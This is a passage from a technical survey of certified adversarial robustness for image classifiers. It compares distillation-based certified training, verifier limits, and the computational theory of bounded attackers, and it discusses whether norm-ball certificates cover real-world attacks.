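Here t_i is the teacher's feature for the original picture, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The numbers l_i and u_i are weighted averages of the student's feature under attack and its interval bounds, with the same weight α as in CC-IBP. The penalty therefore pushes both the attacked features and the range of possible features towards the teacher's.

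De Palma trained six networks with each method and reports these averages:

| Dataset and radius | Standard: CC-IBP | Standard: CC-Dist | Certified: CC-IBP | Certified: CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

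All the gains except the one in certified accuracy at 8/255 are too large to be explained by variation between runs. They are still modest, and the largest gain in certified accuracy is 1.16 points.

AD-CERT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet is on average 0.37 points higher than the best earlier result for a ReLU network. This lead is small, given that the 95% confidence intervals for De Palma's certified averages on the same benchmarks are ±0.2 to ±0.5 points.

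Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT and CC-Dist with the same teacher and software. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.20% certified accuracy and CC-Dist reached 59.80%, though CC-Dist had higher standard accuracy. But De Palma's own CC-Dist networks averaged 64.43% certified accuracy, so much of the 5.4-point difference may come from tuning or the choice of teacher.

Careful tuning may matter at least as much as distillation from a teacher. One of the competition's CNN-7 networks, trained with plain MTL-IBP, has a standard accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255, both higher than either distillation method achieves. The comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that distillation has not yet raised the best accuracy this architecture can reach.

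### How much of the gap is due to the verifier

The timeouts that Ladner and colleagues report for the competition's networks show how much of the gap could be due to the verifier. True robust accuracy can be at most the certified share of test pictures plus the undecided share.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified | Undecided | Highest possible true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
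| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

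At 8/255, CNN-7's certified accuracy is 38.2 points below the RobustBench leader's accuracy under attack. A perfect verifier could close at most 1.34 points of that gap, so at least 36.9 points are due to the network itself.

At 2/255, the verifier matters much more. The wide CNN-7 is 15.9 points below the tested WideResNet, and up to 14.3 of those points could come from robust images that α,β-CROWN timed out on before it could verify them.

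Better verifiers could still help indirectly at 8/255. CNN-7 is weak there partly because its training had to make it easy to verify. A verifier that could handle adversarially trained networks would make that training unnecessary, but De Palma's test of the teachers shows that current verifiers can't handle them.

### Separating certification from size and data

Melis and colleagues' teacher models make it possible to split the gap further, because each has the same architecture as its student. The next table starts with the large networks from the first comparison and ends with AD-CERT's certified accuracy.

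| | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Large adversarially trained network, under attack | 76.14% | 73.71% |
| CNN-7 teacher, under attack | 72.41% | 41.99% |
| CNN-7 student, under attack | 68.39% | 36.69% |
| CNN-7 student, certified | 65.08% | 35.84% |

At a radius of 2/255, the three steps down are similar, at 3.7, 4.0 and 3.3 points. At 8/255, they are 31.7, 5.3 and 0.9 points. Most of the gap at 8/255 is therefore in the first step, between two adversarially trained networks, neither of which has a useful certificate. That step comes from differences in architecture, size, data and training recipe.

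Standard accuracy follows a different pattern. At 8/255, it falls by 20 points from the leader to the teacher and by another 20 from the teacher to the student. At 2/255, almost all of the loss is between the teacher (88.67%) and the student (79.21%).

Melis and colleagues also trained a student at 2/255 with the same teacher but without the interval term. It matched the teacher's standard accuracy, at 88.64%, and slightly exceeded its accuracy under attack, at 73.62%. A CNN-7 can therefore be as accurate as the teacher, so the loss in accuracy comes from the interval term.

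### Would larger networks and more data help?

Adversarial training gains a great deal from extra data. The best RobustBench entry at 8/255 trained without extra or synthetic images reaches 58.09% robust accuracy, 15.6 points below the leader. A better architecture and training recipe can evidently also help a lot, since even a small ResNet-18 trained without extra data reaches 52.48%, 10 points above Melis and colleagues' CNN-7 teacher.

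Certified training has gained less from larger networks. At 8/255, the wide CNN-7's true robust accuracy is at most 35.92% and the ordinary one's is at least 35.49%, so the extra width improved true robustness by at most 0.43 points. At 2/255, fewer pictures can be certified for the wide network, but the ranges overlap too much to tell whether it is more or less robust. Width raised certified accuracy only on TinyImageNet, by 0.54 points.

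SortNet is also evidence that size isn't the main explanation. According to *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), the CIFAR-10 version has six fully connected layers with a hidden size of 5,120. That makes about 120 million weights, a third as many as the leader has. Each neuron sorts the sizes of its inputs and combines them with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, so an ℓ∞ change can't grow from one layer to the next. SortNet is therefore a Lipschitz network for ℓ∞, and its certificates need no search.

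This design works best at the large radius. Without extra data, SortNet certifies 40.39% at 8/255, compared with 35.84% for AD-CERT. It does worse than AD-CERT at 2/255 (56.94% compared with 65.08%) and on TinyImageNet (18.18% compared with 28.19%). De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255. SortNet's advantage over AD-CERT at that radius is consistent with this, but its result is still 32 points below the leader's, even with generated data.

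*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* tested the effect of more data by adding generated images to the training sets of four certified methods, and certified accuracy improved for all of them. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet gained 1.39 points, so lack of data explains only a small part of the gap on that dataset. On CIFAR-100, SortNet's certified accuracy rose from 9.2% to 17.28%, so a shortage of data can seriously limit certified accuracy when each class has few examples.

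Certified training therefore gains less than adversarial training from the same resources. Interval errors tend to grow with the number of neurons and layers, so certified training has more error to suppress in a larger network. Adversarial training has no such errors and can use the added capacity to fit more data.

### Do certified defences generalise worse?

In 2022, *Certified defences hurt generalisation* reported that certified defences had worse accuracy, robustness and fairness than empirical ones. It suggested that this was because the training has to satisfy a large number of relaxed constraints, and because adversarial changes often point in the same direction as the differences that distinguish one class from another. A network that ignores such changes would then also ignore useful information.

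Later work has weakened the first part of this claim. Blended losses put much less weight on the relaxed constraints. At 2/255, they raised CNN-7's certified accuracy from 55.99% to 66.04% and its standard accuracy from 67.49% to 83.54%. These networks are still less accurate than adversarially trained ones, but the gap is far smaller.

Certified models are not always less robust. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, Melis and colleagues' teacher kept 93.83% accuracy under attack, while the student had a certified accuracy of 93.98%. The teacher's figure is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy and the student's is a lower bound, so the student is provably more robust on these test pictures. However, the two figures differ by only 15 pictures in 10,000, and MNIST is the easiest of the standard datasets.

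On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the older conclusion still holds. The student is less accurate than its teacher on both unaltered and attacked images. This fits the second hypothesis, since a larger radius covers more of the differences between classes. It doesn't prove that hypothesis, because interval errors also grow with the radius and would produce a similar drop in accuracy.

### Overlapping classes

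The data itself could also limit certified accuracy. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, and it is above zero if some inputs could belong to more than one class. Requiring robustness can raise this minimum, because two pictures from different classes may share an altered version, and no classifier can give that version both correct labels. Zhang and Sun applied this argument to certified training in 2024.

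Suppose, for example, that class A is spread evenly between 0 and 1, class B evenly between 1 and 2, and both are equally common. A classifier that switches at 1 makes no errors. If an attacker can move each input by 0.1, every input between 0.9 and 1.1 can cross the boundary, so robust accuracy is at most 90%. Moving the boundary doesn't help, because it raises robust accuracy on one class and lowers it on the other by at least as much.

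The argument assumes that an altered input keeps its original label. Using it to calculate a number for photographs also requires estimating how the classes are distributed, because nobody knows the true distribution. With only a few thousand training pictures per class, the estimate depends heavily on the method used.

A limit of this kind applies to every classifier, certifiable or not, so it can't explain why a certified network does worse than an adversarially trained one on the same images. The leader's 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255 is also strong evidence that any such limit is far above 42%, though it isn't proof, because a better attack could lower the figure.

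Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on synthetic data of varying quality and fitted formulas to the results. From these formulas, they roughly estimate that accuracy under attack at 8/255 would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic data.

They then showed people the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had misclassified. Average human accuracy on all 10,000 pictures came to 90.46%, assuming that people would label the other 7,371 correctly. Using these answers and GPT-4's, they judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. The assumption that an attack leaves the label unchanged is false for those pictures.

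The study had only three participants, all from the research team, and its agreement with the predicted limit may be partly luck. But even a limit well below 90% would be far above the best certified accuracy of 41.78%.

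## What does it cost to assume an attacker with unlimited computing power?

A certificate guarantees that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the perturbation set, which rules out even adversarial examples that nobody could ever find. It therefore protects against a computationally unbounded attacker, who finds any adversarial example that exists, however long the search takes. The two conditions are equivalent because this attacker fails exactly when the set contains no adversarial examples.

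A computationally bounded attacker can run only feasible computations, which theorists usually take to mean those that finish in polynomial time. This attacker may fail even though an adversarial example exists, which adds a term to the inequality from the first section:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy against the best bounded attacker ≤ empirical robust accuracy

If the two middle terms are far apart, certificates demand much more than a defender needs.

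### The case for the assumption and the case against it

The main advantage of assuming an unbounded attacker is that the defender doesn't have to guess what future attacks will look like. Most published defences failed because someone wrote a better attack, but neither faster computers nor AI agents that write attacks can break a valid certificate. The assumption also simplifies the mathematics. A verifier only has to bound a function over a region, while a proof against attackers with limited computing power has to cover every fast algorithm, including those nobody has invented.

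The main argument against this assumption comes from cryptography, which protects systems that an unbounded attacker could break. If someone encrypts a long message with a 128-bit key, such an attacker can try every key and keep the one that produces readable text. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, so at a trillion keys a second the search would take about ten billion billion years. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, apply the same reasoning to classifiers, arguing that adversarial examples are not a problem if they exist but are too hard to find.

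NP-hardness alone doesn't give this protection, because it concerns only the worst case, and PGD easily finds adversarial examples on ordinary networks. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on almost every randomly generated instance.

### A game between a challenger and an attacker

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, asked whether a classifier could be safe from bounded attackers while an unbounded one could still break it. They define robustness through a game, as cryptographers do for encryption and signatures:

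1. The challenger draws training examples, trains a classifier h on them, and draws a fresh test input x with its correct label y.
2. The challenger gives x and y to the attacker, who may also run h on any input and draw more examples from the same source.
3. The attacker returns an input x′.

The classifier h may reject an input instead of labelling it. An attacker who changes x to x′ wins if the two differ in at most b positions (their Hamming distance is at most b) and h gives x′ a label other than y rather than rejecting it. An attacker who leaves x unchanged wins if h fails to return y, so rejecting an unchanged input counts as an error.

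The classifier's computational risk is at most R if every polynomial-size attacker wins with probability at most R plus a negligible amount, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c as the input length n grows.

The input x must be drawn at random. For any single picture with an adversarial example, a short program could store that example and print it, so no one example is hard for every program to find. A guarantee against bounded attackers therefore has to be a probability over many inputs, whereas an ordinary certificate can apply to one picture.

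### Attaching a signature to every input

Garg and colleagues build their classifier from digital signatures. A signature scheme creates a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Someone who has only the public key and a signed message can't feasibly produce a valid signature for a different message.

The construction starts with any classifier f that is usually right but vulnerable to small changes. Garg and colleagues create a fresh pair of keys for each input x, sign x with the private key and attach the public key to it. The new classifier rejects anything without a valid signature. Using one key pair for all inputs would be simpler, but a learner sees only examples, so it would have no way to obtain the public key, and nobody without the private key could generate new examples.

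This allows a new attack, in which the attacker replaces the public key with one of their own and signs an altered picture. To prevent it, the construction stores the public key in an error-correcting code, a longer and redundant form from which a decoder can recover the original even if some of the bits are wrong. With s for the signature and K for the encoded key, the new classifier is

h(x, s, K) = f(x) if s is a valid signature of x under the key decoded from K, and "reject" otherwise

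Suppose x is a picture of 784 black or white pixels, and flipping ten of them makes f wrong. The signature has 400 bits, the encoded key has 10,000, and the decoder can correct up to 1,000 wrong bits. The attacker may change 1,000 bits in total. A bounded attacker has these options:

| Attacker's move | Result |
|---|---|
| Change the signature or the key, but not the picture | The label stays the same, or h rejects the input |
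| Change the picture and keep the signature | h rejects the input |
| Change the picture and forge a signature under the original key | Not feasible |
| Change the picture and sign it with a new key | The decoder restores the original key, so h rejects the input |

An unbounded attacker flips the ten pixels and then tries up to 2⁴⁰⁰ signatures until one is valid. This changes at most 410 bits, well within the limit.

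The security proof turns any successful attacker into a forger. The forger samples a picture, obtains a signature for it and the public key, encodes the key and runs the attacker on the result. If the attacker wins with a changed picture, the output contains a valid signature for a picture that nobody signed. The attacker's chance of winning is therefore at most f's ordinary error rate plus the negligible chance of forging a signature.

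The gap between the two attackers widens as the encoded key gets longer. If the key has n bits, h resists bounded attackers who change a fixed fraction of n bits. An unbounded attacker needs only as many changes as it takes to fool f, plus the length of a signature, which can grow as slowly as a power of log n. Signatures this short require the strong assumption that some functions are easy to compute but take exponential time to invert.

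Replacing f with a better classifier would not always remove the need for signatures. Garg and colleagues show this by starting from a task for which no polynomial-time learner can find a classifier that resists an unbounded attacker. After they add the signatures, every efficiently learned classifier still fails against that attacker, but a classifier that resists bounded attackers exists.

### A classifier that has to answer

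Some systems can't reject an input, such as a self-driving car that has to interpret a traffic sign even if the image looks suspicious. Garg and colleagues give a second construction for this case. Inputs with label 1 contain a valid signature of x, and inputs with label 0 contain a random string that is not a valid signature. Each input repeats its signature or random string n times, and both x and the public key are encoded with an error-correcting code. The classifier answers 1 if at least one of the n copies is a valid signature.

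With 10,000 copies of a valid signature and a limit of 1,000 changed bits, an attacker can damage at most 1,000 copies. At least 9,000 remain intact, so the classifier still outputs 1. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker has to forge a signature. A computationally bounded attacker can't do this, but an unbounded one can find a valid signature by exhaustive search and write it over a single copy. This works on every input with label 0, which is half of them, so the classifier's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, the same as random guessing.

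Unlike the first construction, this one can't protect an existing classifier, because the label records only whether the signature is valid.

### What the constructions leave unshown

Both tasks are artificial, and photographs don't normally have signatures. In the first construction, f remains as fragile as before, and all the protection comes from the bits added to the picture. Anyone can create a new pair of keys, so the signature doesn't show where the picture came from. An attacker who could submit an entirely new input could alter the picture, sign it and pass the check. Only the limit on the number of changed bits prevents this.

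Cameras could sign their pictures with keys that a classifier already trusts. The classifier could then reject every altered file, but that would include files with harmless changes such as compression. A signature also wouldn't reveal anything done to the scene before the camera took the picture.

Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification allow this kind of robustness. They argue that the result still matters because no one had proved that computational hardness could help a defender at all. They also suggest looking for certificates that cover only attackers with limited computing power, which might prove better accuracy for existing defences.

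### Any such advantage requires hard problems

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose bounded attackers win the game with probability at most α and unbounded ones with probability at least β, where β is noticeably larger. Suppose also that it is easy to draw examples and to check the distance between two inputs. Then it is possible to efficiently generate logic formulas that almost always have a solution, but for which no efficient algorithm can find a solution with more than negligible probability.

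The proof uses the classifier to write the formulas. It trains h, draws a test input x with label y, and translates this statement into a logic formula:

there is an x′ within distance b of x such that h(x′) ≠ y

A solution to the formula is an adversarial example. At least a fraction β of these formulas have solutions, but an efficient algorithm can solve at most a fraction α of them.

The next step widens this gap. If α is 10% and β is 50%, the proof combines many formulas into a single formula, and solving it requires solving at least 30% of the originals. Enough of the originals are almost always solvable, but an efficient algorithm can't reliably find the solutions. Requiring solutions to many of these combined formulas at once reduces the algorithm's chance of success to almost nothing.

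If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could solve all these formulas. A proof that some classifier resists bounded attackers better than unbounded ones would therefore prove that P and NP differ, which is an open problem. For now, any such guarantee has to rest on an unproved assumption, as cryptography does, while a certificate against unbounded attackers doesn't need one.

The converse doesn't produce cryptography, because encryption and signatures need a way to generate a hard problem together with its solution, and this method generates formulas without their solutions. Garg and colleagues ask whether a classifier's computational robustness could also yield cryptographic tools, but leave the question open.

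### Inputs for which efficient attacks always exist

For some kinds of data, limiting the attacker's computing power helps the defender very little. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, study product distributions, in which the input's coordinates are independent. They prove that if a classifier has any constant error rate, a polynomial-time attacker can make it misclassify almost every input by changing about √n of its n coordinates. The attacker only needs to draw examples and look up the classifier's answer and the correct answer for any input.

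The result relies on concentration of measure, the tendency of almost all points in a high-dimensional space to lie close to any set that isn't very small. Suppose an input is a list of 10,000 fair coin tosses and the classifier is wrong whenever there are more than 5,050 heads, which happens about 16% of the time. About 98% of lists have at least 4,900 heads, so an attacker needs to change at most 151 tosses, or 1.5% of the input, to turn any of these lists into one the classifier gets wrong.

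In this example the attacker can see which tosses to change, but a real classifier's errors may form a complicated set. Earlier theorems showed only that a nearby error exists. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed how to find one efficiently.

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, improved the method. Their algorithm goes through the coordinates in order. At each one it estimates how much the value affects the chance of ending in the error region, given the values already fixed, and uses this estimate to decide whether to change it. If the classifier is wrong with probability p, and the attack may fail on a share q of inputs, the number of changes is proportional to at most

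√( n · ln(1/(pq)) )

The original attack needed an error rate well above 1/√n to keep the changes to a small share of the input. The newer attack works even when the error rate is as low as 1/n or 1/n², and a version of it works on Gaussian data under the ℓ1 distance.

These theorems assume that the coordinates are independent, so they don't contradict the signature construction, where the signature depends on the picture it signs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph aren't independent either, and Etesami and colleagues say that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or speech. The theorems also let the attacker replace a coordinate with any value, whereas an ℓ∞ limit allows only a small change to each coordinate.

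### Limits on the defender's computing power

Limited computing power can also hurt the defender, who has to find a robust classifier. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) show in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that, for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few training examples are enough to find it. But the algorithm that finds it may take exponential time.

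*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by the same team, constructs a task in which a classifier must distinguish truly random strings of bits from the output of a pseudorandom generator. The generator uses a large number that is the product of two primes. Anyone who knows the primes can tell the two kinds of string apart, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, no fast (polynomial-time) learner can do better than chance.

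An extra bit that gives the correct label makes the task easy to learn when there is no attacker. But an attacker can change that one bit and leave the learner with the hard problem. A robust classifier still exists, because the generator can produce so few of the possible strings that a random string is almost certainly far from all of its outputs.

Degwekar and colleagues found that, in this example, knowing the primes helps a classifier recognise the generator's output only if the output is unaltered. To recognise altered output, the classifier would have to try every possible set of changes, which is feasible only for a small, fixed number of changes. The researchers used error-correcting codes to build tasks where an efficient classifier can tolerate changes to an eighth of the bits, but no efficient learner can find that classifier.

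They also proved that any task of this type would provide one-way functions, the basic ingredient of cryptography. They would be surprised if ordinary image classification did. They tentatively conclude that if a robust image classifier exists, an efficient way to train it also exists and researchers haven't found it yet. The proof uses a strong definition of "hard to learn", in which one efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner, so tasks that are hard in a weaker sense could still exist.

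Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compare how hard the attacker's and defender's problems are in the worst case. An attacker has to determine whether any change to an input alters the network's answer, while a defender in training has to determine whether any choice of weights rules out all such changes. Because it combines a search over weights with a check of every change, the defender's problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and that most researchers believe is larger. Even with a program that solved NP problems instantly, no efficient way to solve the defender's problem is known. This holds even if the network has to be robust at only one input.

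A defence that runs after the input arrives can instead give the attacker the harder problem. Marro and Lombardi's example, Counter-Attack, runs an exact attack on each input and flags the input if any point within ε gets a different label. If an attacker moves x by at most ε to an x′ with a different label, then x also lies within ε of x′, so the check flags x′. An attacker who may move further than ε has to find an input whose wrong label stays the same everywhere within ε. This problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while running the defence is only NP-hard.

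Marro and Lombardi's defence requires an exact search for every input. If a network is robust at only half of its ordinary inputs, the defence would flag the other half. They present it as a proof of concept to complement robust training.

### How much more must the defender spend?

Polynomial time is a coarse measure, since a defender might resist one polynomial-time attacker but not another who uses more computation. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, compare specific amounts of computation. In their setting, the attacker may submit any input, not just a slightly changed one, and the defender may try to detect the attack. They suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a defender needs about T² operations to build a defence against an attacker who can use T operations, if such a defence exists.

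A single modern GPU performs about 10¹⁵ operations in a second. Taken literally, the rule means a defender would need 10³⁰ operations to resist an attacker who used that GPU for one second, which would take the same GPU about 30 million years. The theorem describes how the required computation grows and ignores constant factors, but a quadratic disadvantage is severe.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) sharpen the result in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* They prove that every classification task learnable within certain limits has a defence, a transferable attack, or both. The defence has size about S and withstands every attacker much smaller than √S. The transferable attack, also of size about S, is a single attack that fools every defender much smaller than √S, using inputs that those defenders can't tell from ordinary ones.

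The proof models the attacker and defender as players in a game, each choosing a small program. A classical theorem shows that such a game has a value, and that each player can get close to their best result by choosing at random among a few programs. If the value favours the attacker, the attacker's mixture of programs is a transferable attack. If it favours the defender, the defender's mixture becomes part of a defence that flags some of the inputs on which the mixture and the trained classifier disagree.

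The theorem's guarantees are weak. For one choice of settings, the attack causes errors on at least 21% of its inputs. The alternative is a defence that may be wrong on up to 54% of an attacker's inputs, or that flags them at a rate only 0.1 percentage points different from its rate for ordinary inputs. The theorem is more useful as evidence of how computing budgets matter than as a way to build a usable defence.

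Public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can read it, allows a simple transferable attack. Each ordinary input contains the correct label, a bit y, next to an encrypted copy of it. A classifier can learn to read the unencrypted bit. The attacker replaces that bit with a random one and leaves the encrypted copy alone. The classifier is now wrong half the time, and no defender with limited computing power can detect the change. A defender with unlimited computing power could decrypt the copy, so in this task the limit helps only the attacker.

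The same paper constructs a task in which an input can have many valid answers. Under several cryptographic assumptions, every fixed model with a limited running time is open to attack on this task, but a defender who does extra computation after each input arrives can resist. In practice, however, Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and others in which none of the tested defences that adapt to each input improved on fixed models, and all of them took longer to run.

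An attacker may also have limited access to the classifier rather than limited computing power. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) consider an attacker who can only submit inputs and see the classifier's answers. They ask how many queries this attacker needs to do about as well as the best attacker with full access. A service could limit how many queries each user makes, but this limit gives no protection once the attacker has a copy of the weights.

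### What exact search finds that gradient attacks miss

None of these theorems shows how much difference the assumption makes for an ordinary image classifier. This can be tested directly by running an exact search and a gradient attack on the same network, because the exact search does what an unbounded attacker would do. Tjeng and colleagues did this in 2017, and the table shows their results for one small convolutional design, trained separately for each dataset and radius using linear bounds. The last column counts only pictures that the network classified correctly before any attack.

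| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Wrong without attack | Wrong under PGD | Wrong under exact search | Share of vulnerable pictures that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | at least 49.84% | at least 15% |

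PGD overstated the network's robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points at a radius of 0.4, but by only about a quarter of a point at 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was far more likely to fail to find an adversarial example when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the allowed region.

These figures are for one attack from 2017, and testers now combine several. Marro and Lombardi compared a pool of seven simple attacks with the exact solver from Tjeng and colleagues, using about 2,250 test pictures from each dataset and nine small networks per dataset. They measured the distance to the nearest adversarial example each method found. The pool overestimated this distance by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the error was less than one step of pixel value in 98% of cases.

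An overestimate of 4% means that if the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of 0.100, the attacks find one at 0.104. Only a test at a radius between those values would wrongly suggest that the network is robust at that picture. The attacks therefore give the wrong answer mainly for pictures where the network is nearly robust anyway.

A much faster version of the pool did about as well, with average errors of 4.7% and 2.0%. It took about eight hours on one desktop computer, whereas the full experiment, including the exact searches, used about 45,000 processor-core hours. On these networks, an attacker limited to the faster version would have done only slightly worse.

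The study has two weaknesses. Its networks have at most about 80,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 networks classify no more than 56% of unaltered pictures correctly. Marro and Lombardi also had to leave out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases where the solver didn't find the exact distance in time. Attacks may do worst in those cases.

For larger networks, certificates limit how much an attacker with unlimited computing power could gain over AutoAttack, because no attacker can succeed on a certified picture. The limit is the network's accuracy under AutoAttack minus its certified accuracy. For the AD-CERT network on CIFAR-10, that is 0.85 percentage points at 8/255 and 3.3 points at 2/255, so adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses on this network can explain very little of the 32-point gap at 8/255 between the best certified and tested models.

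SoundnessBench shows, with planted counterexamples, that the difference can be much larger in a network built so that attacks miss its adversarial examples. It could also be larger in the top-ranked adversarially trained networks, which are too big for exact search. If most of the images that such a network still classifies correctly under attack are truly robust, a better verifier could in principle certify them. But if many have adversarial examples that are too hard to find, no sound verifier can certify those, and any guarantee for them would have to assume an attacker with limited computing power and rely on an unproved hardness assumption.

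## Do certificates cover the attacks that deployed systems meet?

A certificate holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power who can change the input by a distance of at most ε. Real attackers have limited computing power, but they can change the input by more than ε. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) lists several such attacks that researchers have made: glasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition, patches that make a vehicle read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and web content that makes an ad blocker treat an advertisement as ordinary content.

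The ℓp in the title stands for the family of distances that includes ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within ε of the original input under one of these distances. Norm balls give the attacker too much power in one respect, because they allow exact control of every pixel value. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign lacks that control but can change a few pixels by far more than ε allows.

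### Changes outside the ball

The table gives the distances for three everyday changes to a CIFAR-10 picture, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Change | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change under the usual limits | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.5 |
| Brighten every value by a tenth of the range | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Cover a 5-by-5 square with a sticker | up to 1 | up to 8.7 |
| Move a sharp vertical edge between black and white by one pixel | 1 | 9.8 |

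People would usually give the changed picture the same label, but all three changes are far outside the usual limits. A small rotation has much the same effect as the third change, because it moves every edge that is not at the centre.

Some changes outside the certified ball are invisible. For example, raising every value in an ImageNet picture by one intensity level moves it beyond LipNeXt's ℓ2 radius of 1. Cullen and colleagues argue more generally that certified radii are often too small to rule out imperceptible attacks.

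An attacker can also exploit the choice of distance. In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues show how far a certificate of radius r in the ℓp distance reaches in another distance, ℓq, for inputs with d values:

min( d^(1/q − 1/p), 1 ) · r

An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing a single pixel value by nine steps on the 0–255 scale leaves the certified region.

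### Certificates for rotations and patches

A verifier can handle some of these changes by representing them with a few numbers. For example, Mangal and colleagues cite work that represents a rotation by its parameters and bounds those parameters as if they were inputs.

For example, if an attacker may rotate a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 10 degrees either way, the verifier can divide the 20-degree range into 200 pieces of a tenth of a degree. Within each piece, the outermost pixels move by about a fiftieth of a pixel from their positions at the middle angle. If the rotation blends neighbouring pixels linearly, no pixel value differs from its value at the middle angle by more than about 7/255. An ordinary ℓ∞ verifier can therefore cover the whole range with 200 proofs at that radius.

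A radius of 7/255 is still difficult for current networks, but the verifier can use smaller pieces. Using 2,000 pieces instead of 200 reduces the radius to 0.7/255, which makes each proof much easier but requires ten times as many proofs. The number of pieces also multiplies when the attacker can combine changes, so 200 angles and 50 levels of brightness give 10,000 pieces.

A proof against patches has to be divided differently, with one case for each place the patch could go. A 5-by-5 patch fits into a 32-by-32 picture in 784 places, and for each one the proof must let the patch's 75 colour values vary over their whole range. With two patches, there are about 307,000 pairs of places to check. Every such proof also covers only the changes that its designer listed, so a network certified for rotations of up to 10 degrees may fail at 11.

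Ideally, a certificate would cover every change that leaves a picture's meaning intact, but Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can define that set formally. A second network could judge whether two pictures show the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the certificate unsound. Mangal and colleagues add that training for ℓp robustness has also improved robustness to other changes in some experiments. This is a reason to use such training, though it doesn't prove robustness to those other changes.

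### Stable answers and correct answers

The main argument of Cullen and colleagues applies even to attacks inside the ball. A certificate can cover a wrong answer, so an input that someone has already attacked can receive a certificate for its wrong label.

A randomised classifier could ignore its input and give one fixed class a probability of 0.75 for every picture. With σ = 0.5, the two-class formula for randomised smoothing would give every picture a certified radius of 0.34. But on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, the classifier would be right 10% of the time.

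This classifier scores poorly on certified accuracy in a test, because that measure counts only correct answers. In deployment, the correct answers are unknown, and because every input gets a certificate, the certificates don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose an input is a single number, and a network answers "ship" below 1 and "truck" above it. The system accepts an answer only if it is certified at a radius of 0.5. An attacker starts with a ship at 0.9. Moving it by 0.7, to 1.6, puts it 0.6 beyond the boundary, so the system certifies "truck". If the attacker can move it by at most 0.5, it gets no further than 1.4, which is only 0.4 beyond the boundary, so the system does not certify the answer.

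Cullen and colleagues conclude that users of a deployed system get reliable information only when it does not issue a certificate. They also warn that attackers who can see certificates learn something useful from them. Users learn little from a radius alone, because an ℓ2 radius of 2 might cover every other image in one dataset and none in another.

### The case for certifying norm balls

Mangal and colleagues had defended this research two years earlier. They treat robustness in a norm ball as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, because a network whose answer changes when the input is altered invisibly is relying on something no person would use. They also argue that certificates end the cycle of defences and stronger attacks, and they state the guarantee precisely in two theorems.

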